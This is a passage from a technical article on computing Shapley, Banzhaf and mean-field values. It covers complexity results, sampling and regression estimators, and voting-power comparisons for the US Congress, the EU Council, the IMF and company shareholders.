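If v(S with i) is greater than v(S with j) for at least one S, then i scores strictly higher, because every coalition of the other players has positive probability. If i and j are interchangeable, they get equal scores. So in every complete simple game, including every weighted voting game, the mean-field values at a fixed point with T above 1/4 rank the players exactly as the Shapley and Banzhaf values do. For monotone games with values between 0 and M, the threshold is M/4.

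The proof requires one player to dominate the other coalition by coalition. Larger total contributions at every coalition size aren't enough, because players join with different probabilities, so coalitions of the same size no longer have equal weights. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the prairie and Atlantic provinces, since neither dominates the other.

Below the threshold, a dominated player can score higher than the player that dominates it. Suppose player 1 earns 1 alone, player 2 earns 0.99 alone, and they earn 1 together. Player 1 dominates, but at T = 0.1, starting from 1/2 and updating one player at a time with player 2 first, the iteration converges to scores of about 0.02 for player 1 and 0.44 for player 2. Player 2 becomes almost certain to join, which leaves player 1 with almost nothing to add. Bian and colleagues used temperatures from 0.1 to 1, so this guarantee doesn't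 cover all their settings.

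## The cost of exact computation and the accuracy of sampling

The Shapley, Banzhaf and mean-field values all depend on the value of every coalition. The Banzhaf value of player i, for example, adds v(S)/2ⁿ⁻¹ for each coalition S that contains i and subtracts v(S)/2ⁿ⁻¹ for each one that doesn't. Without further knowledge of the game, an exact calculation therefore needs all 2ⁿ values, about a billion for 30 players. If computing each value requires training a model for one second, the calculation takes 34 years.

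Enumeration is practical for small voting bodies, where the rules give v(S) directly, but each extra player doubles the work. Napel describes an easy way to program it, in which each coalition corresponds to a binary number and a loop from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 visits every coalition. In a five-player game, for example, {1, 3, 5} is 10101, or 21.

### Why weighted voting games are hard

Results in complexity theory make it very unlikely that there is a general way to calculate power in a weighted voting game from the weights without going through the coalitions, even though the game takes only n + 1 numbers to write down.

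Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution. The class #P contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions there are. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

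Voting power leads to such problems because swings depend on sums of weights. Luxembourg would have had a swing if some of the weights 4, 4, 4, 2 and 2 had added up to exactly 11. In general, a voter with weight 1 has one swing for every set of other voters whose weights add up to q − 1, so counting these swings means counting the subsets with a given total. In *NP-completeness of some problems concerning voting games*, Prasad and Kelly (1990) proved that computing the Banzhaf value is #P-complete and that deciding whether it is nonzero is NP-complete.

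Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, proved that computing the Shapley–Shubik index is #P-complete. Their argument uses games with one voter of weight 1 and m others, in which every set of the others with the total weight that makes the weight-1 voter decisive has the same number of members, k. The weight-1 voter's index is then the number of such sets times k!(m − k)!/(m + 1)!, so computing the index also gives the number of sets. Matsui and Matsui (1998), in *NP-completeness for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, showed that computing either the Shapley–Shubik or the Banzhaf index is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems.

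Exact computation remains hard even when limited to the most important voters. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games*, Matsui and Matsui take a list of whole numbers with an even total M and add two voters with weights M + 1 and M, under simple majority rule. The heavier of the two has more power only if some of the original numbers add up to exactly M/2. So it is NP-hard even to tell whether the two heaviest voters have equal power.

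Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra (2008), in *The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison*, explain that any problem in #P can be translated into a voting game where a player's number of swings equals the answer. No such translation exists for the Shapley–Shubik count, the number of arrival orders in which the player is pivotal. That number can never be 7, for example, because each swing contributes s!(n − s − 1)! orders, which is always even with four or more players, and with three or fewer players there are at most six orders. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that the answer can still be recovered from the Shapley–Shubik count by a fast calculation, so this difference doesn't make the index easier to compute.

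A company may have to choose between two consortia, or a country may want to compare two sets of EU voting weights. Deciding which of two weighted games gives a player more power is complete for the class PP under both the Shapley and Banzhaf indices. PP contains yes-or-no problems that ask whether more than half of the possible solutions pass a fast test, and it includes all of NP. The comparison is therefore hard even when the scores themselves aren't needed. *Control by Adding Players to Change or Maintain the Shapley-Shubik* (2024) considers an even harder question, whether someone can add players to a game so that an existing player's power changes or stays the same. This problem is complete for the larger class NP^PP, because it requires searching over possible additions and making a comparison for each one.

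Unless P = NP, these results also rule out a fast general algorithm for exact K-step variational values, because it would have to compute the Banzhaf value when K = 1 and the starting probabilities are 1/2. Later rounds need the same kind of sum over coalitions, but with unequal probabilities.

### Counting coalitions by weight and size

Hardness results describe the worst case, and the values are much easier to compute for most voting bodies. Whether a coalition wins depends only on its total weight, so an algorithm can group coalitions of the same weight. Dynamic programming counts the coalitions in each group by adding one voter at a time.

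Take the game [4; 2, 2, 1, 1] and one of the voters with weight 2. The other voters have weights 2, 1 and 1. The count starts with the empty coalition. Adding the voter with weight 2 creates one coalition of weight 2, and adding each of the others creates a copy of every existing coalition with one more member and one more unit of weight. The result is:

| Total weight of the others | 0 members | 1 member | 2 members | 3 members |
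|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weight-2 voter has a swing when the other members of the coalition have a total weight of 2 or 3. This happens once with one other member and three times with two, which gives one winning coalition of size 2 and three of size 3. A weight-1 voter has a swing only when the other members have a total weight of exactly 3, which happens twice, both times in a winning coalition of size 3.

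With four players, the Shapley weight of a coalition of one or two others is 1/12. The Shapley values are therefore 4/12 = 1/3 for each weight-2 voter and 2/12 = 1/6 for each weight-1 voter. The Banzhaf values are 4/8 = 1/2 and 2/8 = 1/4.

Computing the Banzhaf value requires only the total of each row, while the Shapley value also requires the coalition sizes. In Matsui and Matsui's survey, the algorithm that also tracks sizes takes a number of steps proportional to n²q for each player. Computing the Banzhaf value without tracking sizes takes about nq steps.

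If each state and the District of Columbia votes as a bloc, the US Electoral College has 51 voters and a quota of 270. It has more than two quadrillion coalitions, but n²q is only about 700,000. Matsui and Matsui report that a program calculated the power indices of all 51 voters in a few minutes on an ordinary 1990s workstation.

This doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the running time depends on the size of the quota, not on the number of digits needed to write it. With a 30-digit quota, the table could need 10³⁰ rows.

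The same method gives the mean-field values if the table holds probabilities instead of counts. As with the Banzhaf value, the table doesn't need to track coalition sizes. In the example at T = 1, the first round gives a weight-2 voter a score of 1/2 and a joining probability of 0.622, and a weight-1 voter a score of 1/4 and a joining probability of 0.562. A weight-2 voter's two-step value is the probability that the others then have a total weight of 2 or 3, which is 0.545. A weight-1 voter's two-step value is 0.264.

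Matsui and Matsui's survey also gives an algorithm whose running time is proportional to n² times the number of minimal winning coalitions, which are winning coalitions that would lose if any member left. It suits games with few such coalitions, but the Electoral College has about 51 trillion. The algorithm also relies on the players' weights. Aziz (2008), in *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games*, shows that computing the Banzhaf value is #P-complete for a simple game described only by a list of its minimal winning coalitions. It is still easy to tell whether a player in such a game has no power, because a powerless player is in none of the listed coalitions.

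### Other games with fast exact answers

All three attributions are fast to compute in any game where the multilinear extension f(x) is fast to compute at every x. A player's Banzhaf value is the difference between two values of f, and so is its score in one mean-field round. The Shapley value takes more work because it is the integral from t = 0 to 1 of fᵢ(t), player i's derivative on the diagonal. Since fᵢ(t) is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, its values at n different points determine the integral.

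With up to four players, three points are enough, because Simpson's rule is exact for polynomials of degree three:

φᵢ = [fᵢ(0) + 4fᵢ(1/2) + fᵢ(1)]/6

The Shapley value is then one sixth of what the player achieves alone, plus two thirds of the Banzhaf value, plus one sixth of the leave-one-out score. For A in the A-B-C game, this gives (0 + 3 + 1)/6 = 2/3.

Some Boolean circuits, which describe a yes-or-no game with AND, OR and NOT gates, have this property. If the inputs to each AND gate involve different players, and the inputs to each OR gate can never be true together, one pass through the circuit calculates f. The pass multiplies probabilities at AND gates, adds them at OR gates and subtracts them from 1 at NOT gates. The A-B-C game can be written as A AND (B OR (NOT B AND C)), which gives a[b + (1 − b)c], the same as a(b + c − bc). Finding a suitable circuit is difficult, since the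 smallest one for some games is exponentially large.

In a more practical example, the players are rows in a database, and v(S) is the answer to a query when only the rows in S are present. Standke and Kimelfeld (2025), in *Tractability Frontiers of the Shapley Value for Aggregate Conjunctive Queries*, classify queries that match rows from several tables, use each table once and then summarise the results. Their condition for fast computation is that the query is hierarchical, meaning that for any two variables, the tables that mention one include all the tables that mention the other, or the two groups of tables don't overlap. A query that matches a list of students to a list of courses through an enrolment table fails this condition, because the student and course variables are both in the enrolment table but each is also in a table without the other. If the question is whether any listed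 student takes any listed course, computing the Shapley value is #P-hard.

How much of the query must be hierarchical depends on the summary. Livshits, Bertossi, Kimelfeld and Sebag showed earlier that for sums and counts, only the variables missing from the output need to be hierarchical. This is because the Shapley value is additive, so the game for a sum splits into a separate game for each row of output. Standke and Kimelfeld show that maximums, minimums and counts of distinct values require all the variables to be hierarchical, while averages and medians require a stricter condition. Removing one row can change the denominator of an average and therefore how much every other result counts. For every query outside the relevant class, some easily computed way of assigning numbers to the results makes the Shapley value #P-hard to compute.

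For yes-or-no queries, the same boundary separates the easy and hard cases of computing the probability of a "yes" when each row is present independently with its own probability. That probability is f(x), so the Banzhaf and mean-field values are also fast to compute for hierarchical yes-or-no queries.

Exact values can be easier to compute for network games than for voting games. In one of Deng and Papadimitriou's examples, cities share the income from the highways between them, and v(S) is the total income from highways with both ends in S. Each city's Shapley value is half the income from the highways that end there, so computing the values for all n cities takes at most about n² additions. The Banzhaf value is the same because players interact only in pairs. The first round of mean-field updates, starting from joining probabilities of 1/2, also gives this value, but later rounds weight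 each highway's income by the probability that the city at the other end joins.

In *A Tractable Class of Cooperative Games Defined by Directed Networks*, Ryzák and Kroupa (2026) study a network where players rate each other. A coalition's value is the sum of the ratings between its members plus, for each member, the lowest rating that member receives from anyone outside the coalition. They write this game as a short sum of unanimity games, which gives fast formulas for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. The two values weight the outside ratings differently. For a player's own score, the r-th lowest rating the player receives has a weight of 1/[r(r + 1)] in the Shapley value and 1/2^r in the Banzhaf value. Both weights are 1/2 for the lowest rating, but for the tenth lowest they are 1/110 and 1/1,024, respectively.

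Decision trees have fast algorithms too. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for the features of a model made of many trees. According to *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023), one version takes time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves per tree and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that is about 230,000 steps, however many features there are. But this version defines v by how the trees are built, so two models with identical predictions can give different scores. Another version averages over a background dataset, and its running time depends on the number of rows in that dataset instead of the squared depth. A newer algorithm computes both Shapley and Banzhaf values for trees that use the same test at every branch of a level. After some preparation, explaining each new prediction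 takes about as long as making it.

### Random orders and random coalitions

Sampling doesn't need any of this structure. Permutation sampling draws random orders of arrival and averages each player's marginal contributions. Each order of n players requires n coalition values and gives one marginal contribution per player. The estimates add up to v(N) because the contributions in each order do.

Mann and Shapley applied this method to the Electoral College in 1960. Matsui and Matsui's survey describes an improvement they found effective, which estimates one player's value at a time. With five players, the method draws a random order of the other four, such as a, b, c, d, and rotates it to get b, c, d, a and so on. It then inserts the target player at each of the five positions in each of the four rotations. One draw produces 20 orders in which the target occupies every position equally often,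 so random variation in the target's position no longer affects the estimate.

For the Banzhaf value, each sample is instead a player's marginal contribution to a coalition formed by coin toss.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples that is always enough. If every marginal contribution is between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of m independent samples is wrong by ε or more is at most

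2 exp(−2mε²)

For a failure probability of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, m = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 samples per player. This count doesn't depend on the number of players. Estimating the scores of 100 players so that all are within 0.01 at once, also with 95% confidence, takes about 41,500 orders.

With ten players, exact calculation takes much less computation than sampling 18,400 orders, since there are only 1,024 coalitions. With 20 players, sampling that many orders requires about 369,000 coalition values, roughly a third of the number needed for exact calculation. With 100 players, sampling is the only option unless the game has a structure that simplifies the calculation.

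If marginal contributions can be anywhere between −1 and 1, as they can when the players are training data, the required sample is four times as large, about 73,800. Bian and colleagues' bound for this case omits the factor of 2 at the front, which would understate the number of samples needed.

Sampling works badly for very small scores. An error of 0.01 may be small for a voter with a score of 0.3, but it makes the estimate useless for a voter with a score of 0.005. If 30 voters decide by unanimity, each has a Banzhaf value of about 1 in 537 million, so a sample of a few thousand coalitions will almost certainly contain no swings. No fast deterministic method can guarantee a small percentage error in every weighted voting game unless P = NP, because such a method would have to distinguish zero from non-zero scores, which Prasad and Kelly proved NP-complete.

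In model explanation, v(S) is often the model's average output when the features in S are fixed and a background dataset supplies the others. Averaging over 10,000 background rows for each of 10,000 sampled coalitions takes on the order of 100 million model runs. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead drew one background row with each coalition, which reduces the number of runs to the order of 10,000. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* extends this method to a wide class of attributions that includes the Banzhaf value, and proves that the error still shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

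### Using each coalition for every player

Samples can be used more efficiently to estimate the Banzhaf value. The method repeatedly draws a random coalition, including each player independently with probability 1/2, and computes its value. Player i's estimate is the average value of the sampled coalitions with i minus the average value of those without i. Every coalition value contributes to every player's estimate, so this method is usually called maximum sample reuse.

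It works because the other players' coin tosses are independent of i's. If all players instead share a random joining probability, the same subtraction estimates the prediction value, which for B in the A-B-C game is 1/2 instead of the Shapley value of 1/6. The solution is to compare only coalitions of the same size:

φᵢ(v) = (1/n) × [v(N) + Σ (average v with i − average v without i)]

The sum runs over sizes from 1 to n − 1, and both averages are over coalitions of that size. For B, the difference is 0 at size 1 and 1/2 − 1 = −1/2 at size 2, so its Shapley value is (1 − 1/2)/3 = 1/6.

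Reuse doesn't always improve accuracy, because its error depends on how much v itself varies, while the error of an average of marginal contributions depends on how much those contributions vary. If one training example never changes a classifier's accuracy by more than 0.001, but accuracy ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 across random subsets, reuse adds a lot of noise that direct subtraction would cancel. Reuse helps most when there are many players and their contributions are large or erratic.

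### Regression estimators

Regression can remove much of this noise. Kernel Banzhaf uses the same least-squares fit as Li and colleagues, with a constant and one number per player, but estimates the Banzhaf values from a random sample of coalitions instead of all of them.

KernelSHAP does this for the Shapley value. Its regression must match v exactly at the empty coalition and the full group, and it weights the squared error for each other coalition of size s in proportion to

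1/[C(n, s) × s × (n − s)]

In the A-B-C game, the six coalitions that are neither empty nor full all have the same weight. The three players' numbers must add up to 1, and B and C have equal numbers by symmetry. If A's number is a, the sum of squared errors is a² + 2(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 2/3, A's Shapley value.

If v were exactly a constant plus one number per player, a regression on enough different coalitions would recover the scores with no error. Otherwise the error depends on the part of v that the regression can't fit. For large samples in the A-B-C game, the table gives the variance of each Banzhaf estimate, multiplied by the number of coalition values used:

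| Method | A | B or C |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contributions | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Maximum sample reuse | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Regression | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The first method draws a random coalition and switches each player in or out in turn, which gives three marginal contributions for four coalition values. Reuse is more accurate than this for A but less accurate for B and C. Regression needs a third as many coalition values as the first method for the same accuracy. A game with eight coalitions is small enough to compute exactly, but the same comparison applies to larger games. Regression improves accuracy little when most of v comes from interactions, as in a unanimity game with many players.

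Leverage-score sampling draws coalitions for a regression in proportion to their leverage. A coalition's leverage is how strongly the fitted value at that coalition depends on the coalition's own value. In the Banzhaf regression, all coalitions have the same leverage, so drawing them by coin toss already does this. In the Shapley regression, a coalition of size s has leverage 1/C(n, s), so each size from 1 to n − 1 should come up equally often. Sampling in proportion to the KernelSHAP weights instead favours very small and very large coalitions. With 20 players, it draws single-player coalitions about five times as often as ten-player ones.

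Standard theorems on least squares then imply that, with high probability, a sample on the order of n log n + n/ε coalitions gives a fit whose squared error over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. For the Banzhaf value, the squared errors in the players' scores therefore add up to at most 4ε times the average squared error of the best fit, so the guarantee is weaker when the best fit is poor.

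Regression-adjusted methods replace the linear approximation with any model g whose scores are easy to compute exactly, such as a set of decision trees. They compute the scores of g, estimate the scores of v − g by sampling, and add the two. Because Shapley and Banzhaf values are additive, the result is correct on average even if g approximates v poorly, provided that the sampling uses different coalitions from those used to fit g. A closer approximation leaves a smaller difference to estimate. Mean-field values aren't additive, but the expected marginal contribution at fixed joining probabilities is, so the adjustment still works within each round.

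### Reusing a sample across mean-field rounds

The joining probabilities change from one mean-field round to the next, so the obvious procedure draws new coalitions every time. Bian and colleagues suggest drawing them once, with fair coins, and reusing their marginal contributions with different weights. In a round with joining probabilities x, the weight on the contribution to S is

Π 2xⱼ × Π 2(1 − xⱼ)

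where the first product covers the members of S and the second covers the other players apart from i. Coalitions that have become more likely get weights above 1, and the rest get weights below 1. The whole calculation then needs about as many coalition values as the Banzhaf value does.

Bian and colleagues mention that this may increase the variance, and leave the question for later work. The average squared weight gives a rough answer:

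Π [1 + (2xⱼ − 1)²]

The product covers all the players except i. It is approximately the factor by which reweighting reduces the effective size of the sample. If all the other players have the same joining probability, it is:

| Joining probability | 25 players | 80 players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 2.6 | 22 |
| 0.75 | 212 | 45 million |

In Bian and colleagues' experiments on real data, the typical joining probability differed from 1/2 by at most about 0.10, and most of the games had no more than 25 players. Reweighting an existing sample would have lost little accuracy there. With 80 players and a lower temperature, a few coalitions could have nearly all the weight, and drawing a new sample would take less computation for the same accuracy.

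With a fixed sample, the iteration can converge to the solution of a slightly different set of equations, so convergence here is not evidence of accuracy. Bian and colleagues tested n, 5n and 10n samples and found that the iteration converged in fewer rounds with larger samples, but the speed of convergence does not measure how far the scores are from the correct ones.

### Why rankings need more samples than scores

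Ranking two players correctly requires a sampling error smaller than the gap between their values, so the number of samples needed grows with one over the square of the gap. If the gap is a tenth as large, ranking the players takes about 100 times as many samples.

In the Victoria scheme, for example, an Atlantic province has a Banzhaf value of 24/512 and a prairie province has 22/512, a gap of about 0.004. Around 1,700 random coalitions are enough to estimate the Atlantic province's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. That error is more than twice the gap, so this many samples can't reliably rank the two provinces. A 95% chance of ranking them correctly requires about 15,200 samples for each province if their values are estimated separately.

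Comparing the provinces directly helps a little. For each random coalition S of the other eight provinces, the sample is v(S with the Atlantic province) − v(S with the prairie province). Of the 256 coalitions, nine win only with the Atlantic province, eight win only with the prairie province, and the remaining 239 give a difference of 0. Detecting the excess of nine over eight by sampling takes about 11,800 draws, although there are only 256 coalitions to check.

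Large games have many more near-ties. If 100 players' scores are spread at random between 0 and 1, the smallest gap between any two is typically about 0.0001. With marginal contributions between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 600 million samples to be 95% sure of ordering that pair correctly. Identifying a top group is often enough, and then only near-ties at its boundary matter.

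In weighted voting games, the voters' weights give the order of their scores, even though the scores themselves are hard to compute. Matsui and Matsui's survey uses this order to improve sampled estimates. If a sample gives a heavier voter 0.030 and the next heaviest 0.034, the most likely values consistent with the known order are 0.032 for both. This correction can leave a tie between voters whose true scores differ.

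## Differences in voting bodies and shareholdings

The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the voters in a weighted vote identically, but they can differ greatly in how much more power they assign to one voter than to another. Suppose one shareholder has 30 votes, 70 others have one vote each, and a motion needs 51 votes to pass.

In a random order of arrival, the large holder is equally likely to come after any number of small holders from 0 to 70. It decides the result if that number is from 21 to 50. These are 30 of the 71 possibilities, so the large holder's Shapley value is 30/71, or about 0.42. The small holders share the remaining 41/71 equally and get about 0.008 each. The large holder's value is about 51 times a small holder's.

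For the Banzhaf value, each small holder votes yes independently with probability 1/2. On average 35 of them vote yes, with a standard deviation of about 4. The large holder decides the vote when this number is between 21 and 50. It falls outside that range only about three times in 10,000, so the large holder's Banzhaf value is 0.9997. A small holder decides only when the others cast exactly 50 yes votes, which has a probability of about 0.00014. The ratio of the large holder's value to a small holder's is about 7,300 to 1. The mean-field ratio is much closer to this than to the Shapley ratio, at about 6,100 to 1 for T = 1.

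### One large voter among many small ones

The Shapley value is lower because it also covers proposals that nearly everyone likes or dislikes. If every shareholder votes yes with probability 0.8, the large holder decides the outcome only about 5% of the time, because the small holders usually pass the proposal on their own.

Adding small voters widens the gap between a large voter's Shapley and normalised Banzhaf values. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) considers simple majority rule where one voter has 20% of the votes and the others share the rest equally. The large voter's Shapley value stays near 25% however many others there are. Its normalised Banzhaf value rises from 48% with 50 small voters to 74% with 100 and 99.9% with 300.

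Let w be the large voter's share of the votes, with w below 1/2, and let the other voters be so numerous that each has almost none. In a random order, the small voters who have arrived by time t hold (1 − w)t of the votes. The large voter decides the outcome if this amount is between 1/2 − w and 1/2, which is true for a fraction w/(1 − w) of arrival times. The Shapley value therefore approaches w/(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.2. When coin tosses determine who joins, the small voters who join hold almost exactly (1 − w)/2 of the votes, which is always within that range, so the Banzhaf value approaches 1.

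A higher quota can reverse the comparison. If it is above (1 + w)/2, the large voter and half of the small ones together still fall short, and the Banzhaf value approaches 0. For a holder with 30% of the votes, this happens at quotas above 65%. The table shows what happens in the 71-shareholder company when the quota rises from 51 to 70:

| Score | Quota of 51 | Quota of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Large holder's Shapley value | 0.42 | 0.42 |
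| Large holder's Banzhaf value | 0.9997 | 0.14 |
| Large holder's normalised Banzhaf value | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Large to small, Shapley | 51 to 1 | 51 to 1 |
| Large to small, Banzhaf | 7,300 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The Shapley value doesn't change because the large holder still decides from exactly 30 of the 71 positions.

These differences depend on one voter keeping a large share. Napel describes limit theorems for bodies in which every member's share becomes negligible. Under certain regularity conditions, the ratio of two voters' Shapley or Banzhaf values then approaches the ratio of their weights, although the Banzhaf result assumes simple majority rule.

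### The US President, House and Senate

A US federal bill needs 218 of the 435 representatives, 51 of the 100 senators and the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers without the signature. Leaving out the Vice-President's tie-breaking vote and the filibuster, this rule gives the following scores:

| Score | President | Each senator | Each representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 16% | 0.44% | 0.09% |
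| Banzhaf value | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Normalised Banzhaf value | 3.8% | 0.33% | 0.15% |

The President has about 37 times a senator's power under the Shapley value and 12 times under the Banzhaf value. If every legislator votes by tossing a coin, both chambers pass a bill 23% of the time and almost never with enough votes to override a veto, so the President decides the outcome in 23% of cases. This is the President's Banzhaf value, and it is higher than the Shapley value of 16%. The President's normalised Banzhaf share is much smaller because the Banzhaf values of all 536 players add up to about 6.

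The result is very sensitive to the probability of a yes vote. If each legislator votes yes with probability 0.6, the President decides about 97% of the time. At 0.7, this falls to about 27%, because Congress can often override a veto.

The two values also disagree about which chamber's members have more power in total. Under the Banzhaf value, the representatives' scores add up to 63% of the total and the senators' to 33%, while under the Shapley value the sums are 40% and 44%. These sums don't measure the power of a chamber that votes as a bloc. If each chamber voted as a bloc, the President would have no power, since the two chambers together could override any veto.

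### The Council of the European Union

Most decisions of the EU Council need at least 55% of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must also include at least four states, but this clause affects so few coalitions that researchers usually leave it out. Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor (2025), in *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans*, calculated both values from 2023 populations:

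| Country | Share of population | Shapley value | Normalised Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.81% | 18.14% | 12.21% |
| France | 15.18% | 13.60% | 10.08% |
| Poland | 8.20% | 6.64% | 6.21% |
| Romania | 4.25% | 3.81% | 3.94% |
| Belgium | 2.62% | 2.62% | 3.08% |
| Malta | 0.12% | 0.83% | 1.74% |

Germany has 22 times Malta's power under the Shapley value and seven times under the Banzhaf value. The high population threshold helps to explain the difference. The Banzhaf value assumes that the other states each vote yes with probability 0.5. If Germany also votes yes, the yes votes represent 59% of the population on average, which isn't enough. Germany's vote matters most when that probability is between about 0.57 and 0.80, a range that the Shapley value includes because it averages over all probabilities from 0 to 1.

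Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, use only the Shapley value because, they argue, countries are more likely to support a bill that others support. Their figures, based on 2022 population data, are similar, at 17.87% for Germany and 0.83% for Malta.

The values rank individual states identically, but they can disagree when some states vote as a bloc. Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden together have about 6% of the EU's population. Kovács and colleagues find that if these states always voted together, their bloc would rank above Germany under the Banzhaf value, but below Germany, France and Italy under the Shapley value. The bloc counts as six states towards the threshold of 15, while Germany has three times the bloc's population, so neither can always replace the other.

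The choice of value also affects which bloc appears to lose more from enlargement. If six Western Balkan countries joined, a bloc of the EU's six founding members would lose 35% of its normalised Banzhaf value but only 9% of its Shapley value. A bloc of the ten countries that joined in 2004 would lose 7% of its normalised Banzhaf value and 13% of its Shapley value. A politician could therefore argue that either bloc would lose more by choosing which value to report.

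### The International Monetary Fund

The IMF's Board of Governors decides most questions by a simple majority of votes and some important ones by 85%. In the April 2026 version of the paper, Petróczy calculates normalised Banzhaf values from the current weights of its 191 members:

| Member | Power at 50% | Power at 85% | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26% | 2.90% | 16.49% |
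| Japan | 5.54% | 2.90% | 6.14% |
| Germany | 4.84% | 2.90% | 5.31% |
| Brazil | 2.05% | 2.58% | 2.22% |

Petróczy doesn't calculate Shapley values for the IMF, but they can be approximated by treating the other members' total yes vote as normally distributed. This gives the United States about 19% under both thresholds and Japan about 6% under the 85% threshold. At 85%, the US Shapley value is roughly three times Japan's, although their Banzhaf values are almost identical.

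The United States and Japan have equal Banzhaf values for decisions that need 85%, although the United States can veto them and Japan can't. The values are equal because random voting almost never produces an 85% majority. Kurz (2016), in *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF*, counted the winning coalitions under the February 2016 weights. They make up about one in 87,000 of all possible coalitions, and most only just reach the threshold, so they need Japan's votes as well as America's. In negotiations over a proposal that most members want, a veto may still be worth more than Japan's votes.

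Kurz computed both values exactly for all 188 members at the time and added up the absolute differences between each member's two shares. At the 85% threshold, the total was 54 percentage points with the July 2015 weights and 52 with the February 2016 weights. Under a simple majority, the total was 9 points in 2015 and 32 in 2016, when members were still paying for their increased quotas.

The choice of value can also affect proposals for reform. Petróczy recommends a threshold of 58% or 59%, because this brings members' normalised Banzhaf values closest to their shares of the votes. At 58%, the United States would have a normalised Banzhaf value of 16.93%. The case for this change is much weaker under the Shapley value, because the US Shapley value hardly depends on the threshold. The change would also make it harder to pass anything, because only about 26% of coalitions would win.

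### What is known about company control

Petróczy rejects the Shapley value for bodies like the IMF because of Leech's test on company shareholders. In *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, Leech used the holdings above 0.25% in 444 large British companies in 1985 or 1986, leaving out companies with a majority shareholder. The smaller holdings were unknown, so Leech calculated each value twice, first assuming that as few people as possible held the remaining shares, then that countless tiny holders did.

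Leech compared the results with outside evidence about control. A 1932 study of American corporations by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, which drew on proxy fights, press reports and Wall Street opinion, had put the usual threshold for working control at about 20% of the votes. The London Stock Exchange's rules defined a controlling shareholder as one with at least 30%. Leech concluded that a good index for the largest shareholder should almost always be close to 1 when the holding is above 30%, often when it is between 20% and 30%, and virtually never when it is below 15%.

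Four companies show how the values differ. The Banzhaf values are normalised, and the ranges cover both assumptions about the unknown holdings.

| Company | Largest holding | Second largest | Shapley value of largest | Banzhaf value of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Life | 22.2% | 3.5% | 0.28 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Liberty | 22.6% | 22.6% | 0.25 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Securicor | 31.6% | 7.3% | 0.45 | 0.93–0.97 |
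| Bulgin | 31.0% | 22.2% | 0.36 | 0.37–0.55 |

The Banzhaf value distinguishes sharply between Sun Life, where the largest shareholder has no serious rival, and Liberty, where two shareholders have almost equal holdings. The Shapley value hardly distinguishes between them. Among the 19 companies whose largest holding was above 40%, the Banzhaf value was above 0.95 in 18, and the Shapley value in only two or three. Leech therefore rejected the Shapley value, but not the Banzhaf value, as a measure of shareholder power.

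The test largely determines the result in advance, because it equates control with an index close to 1. The Shapley value of a 30% holder can't be much above 0.43, whatever the evidence about a particular company. The Banzhaf value doesn't fully meet the criteria either, since it was above 0.95 in only 29 to 32 of the 49 companies with a largest holding above 30%, though a strong second shareholder explains some of the exceptions. Leech also limits the test to influence over company decisions, so its results don't count against using the Shapley value to measure how a prize is divided.

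Evidence from legislatures is thinner. Leech cites William Riker's study of French deputies who changed party in 1953–54, which found no sign that they gained power, as measured by the Shapley value. Steven Brams studied the outcomes of disagreements between the US House and Senate and found more support for the Banzhaf value than for the Shapley value.

### Do voters behave like coins?

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-tossing assumption that people vote independently with probability 1/2. Under this assumption, the typical margin of victory, as a share of the vote, is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. They fitted a curve proportional to n^α to the margins in every US state in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000. Coin tossing implies α = −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16, so margins shrink much less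 with state size than the assumption predicts.

They found the same pattern in elections to US state legislatures, the House and the Senate, and in European national elections from 1950 to 1998. In every case the exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5.

A simulation suggested why. It took presidential votes by congressional district, shifted each year's results to a national tie and reassigned the districts to states at random. This removed national, regional and state swings, and the exponent became −0.494. Real voters respond to the same recessions, scandals and candidates, so their votes don't average out as independent coin tosses would.

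This affects how many votes each country or state should have in a larger body. Napel explains that if citizens vote as if by tossing coins, Penrose's square-root rule follows, under which delegates' Banzhaf values should be proportional to the square roots of their populations. Gelman and colleagues conclude that votes roughly proportional to population are fairer, because a citizen's chance of deciding an election is almost inversely proportional to the number of voters.

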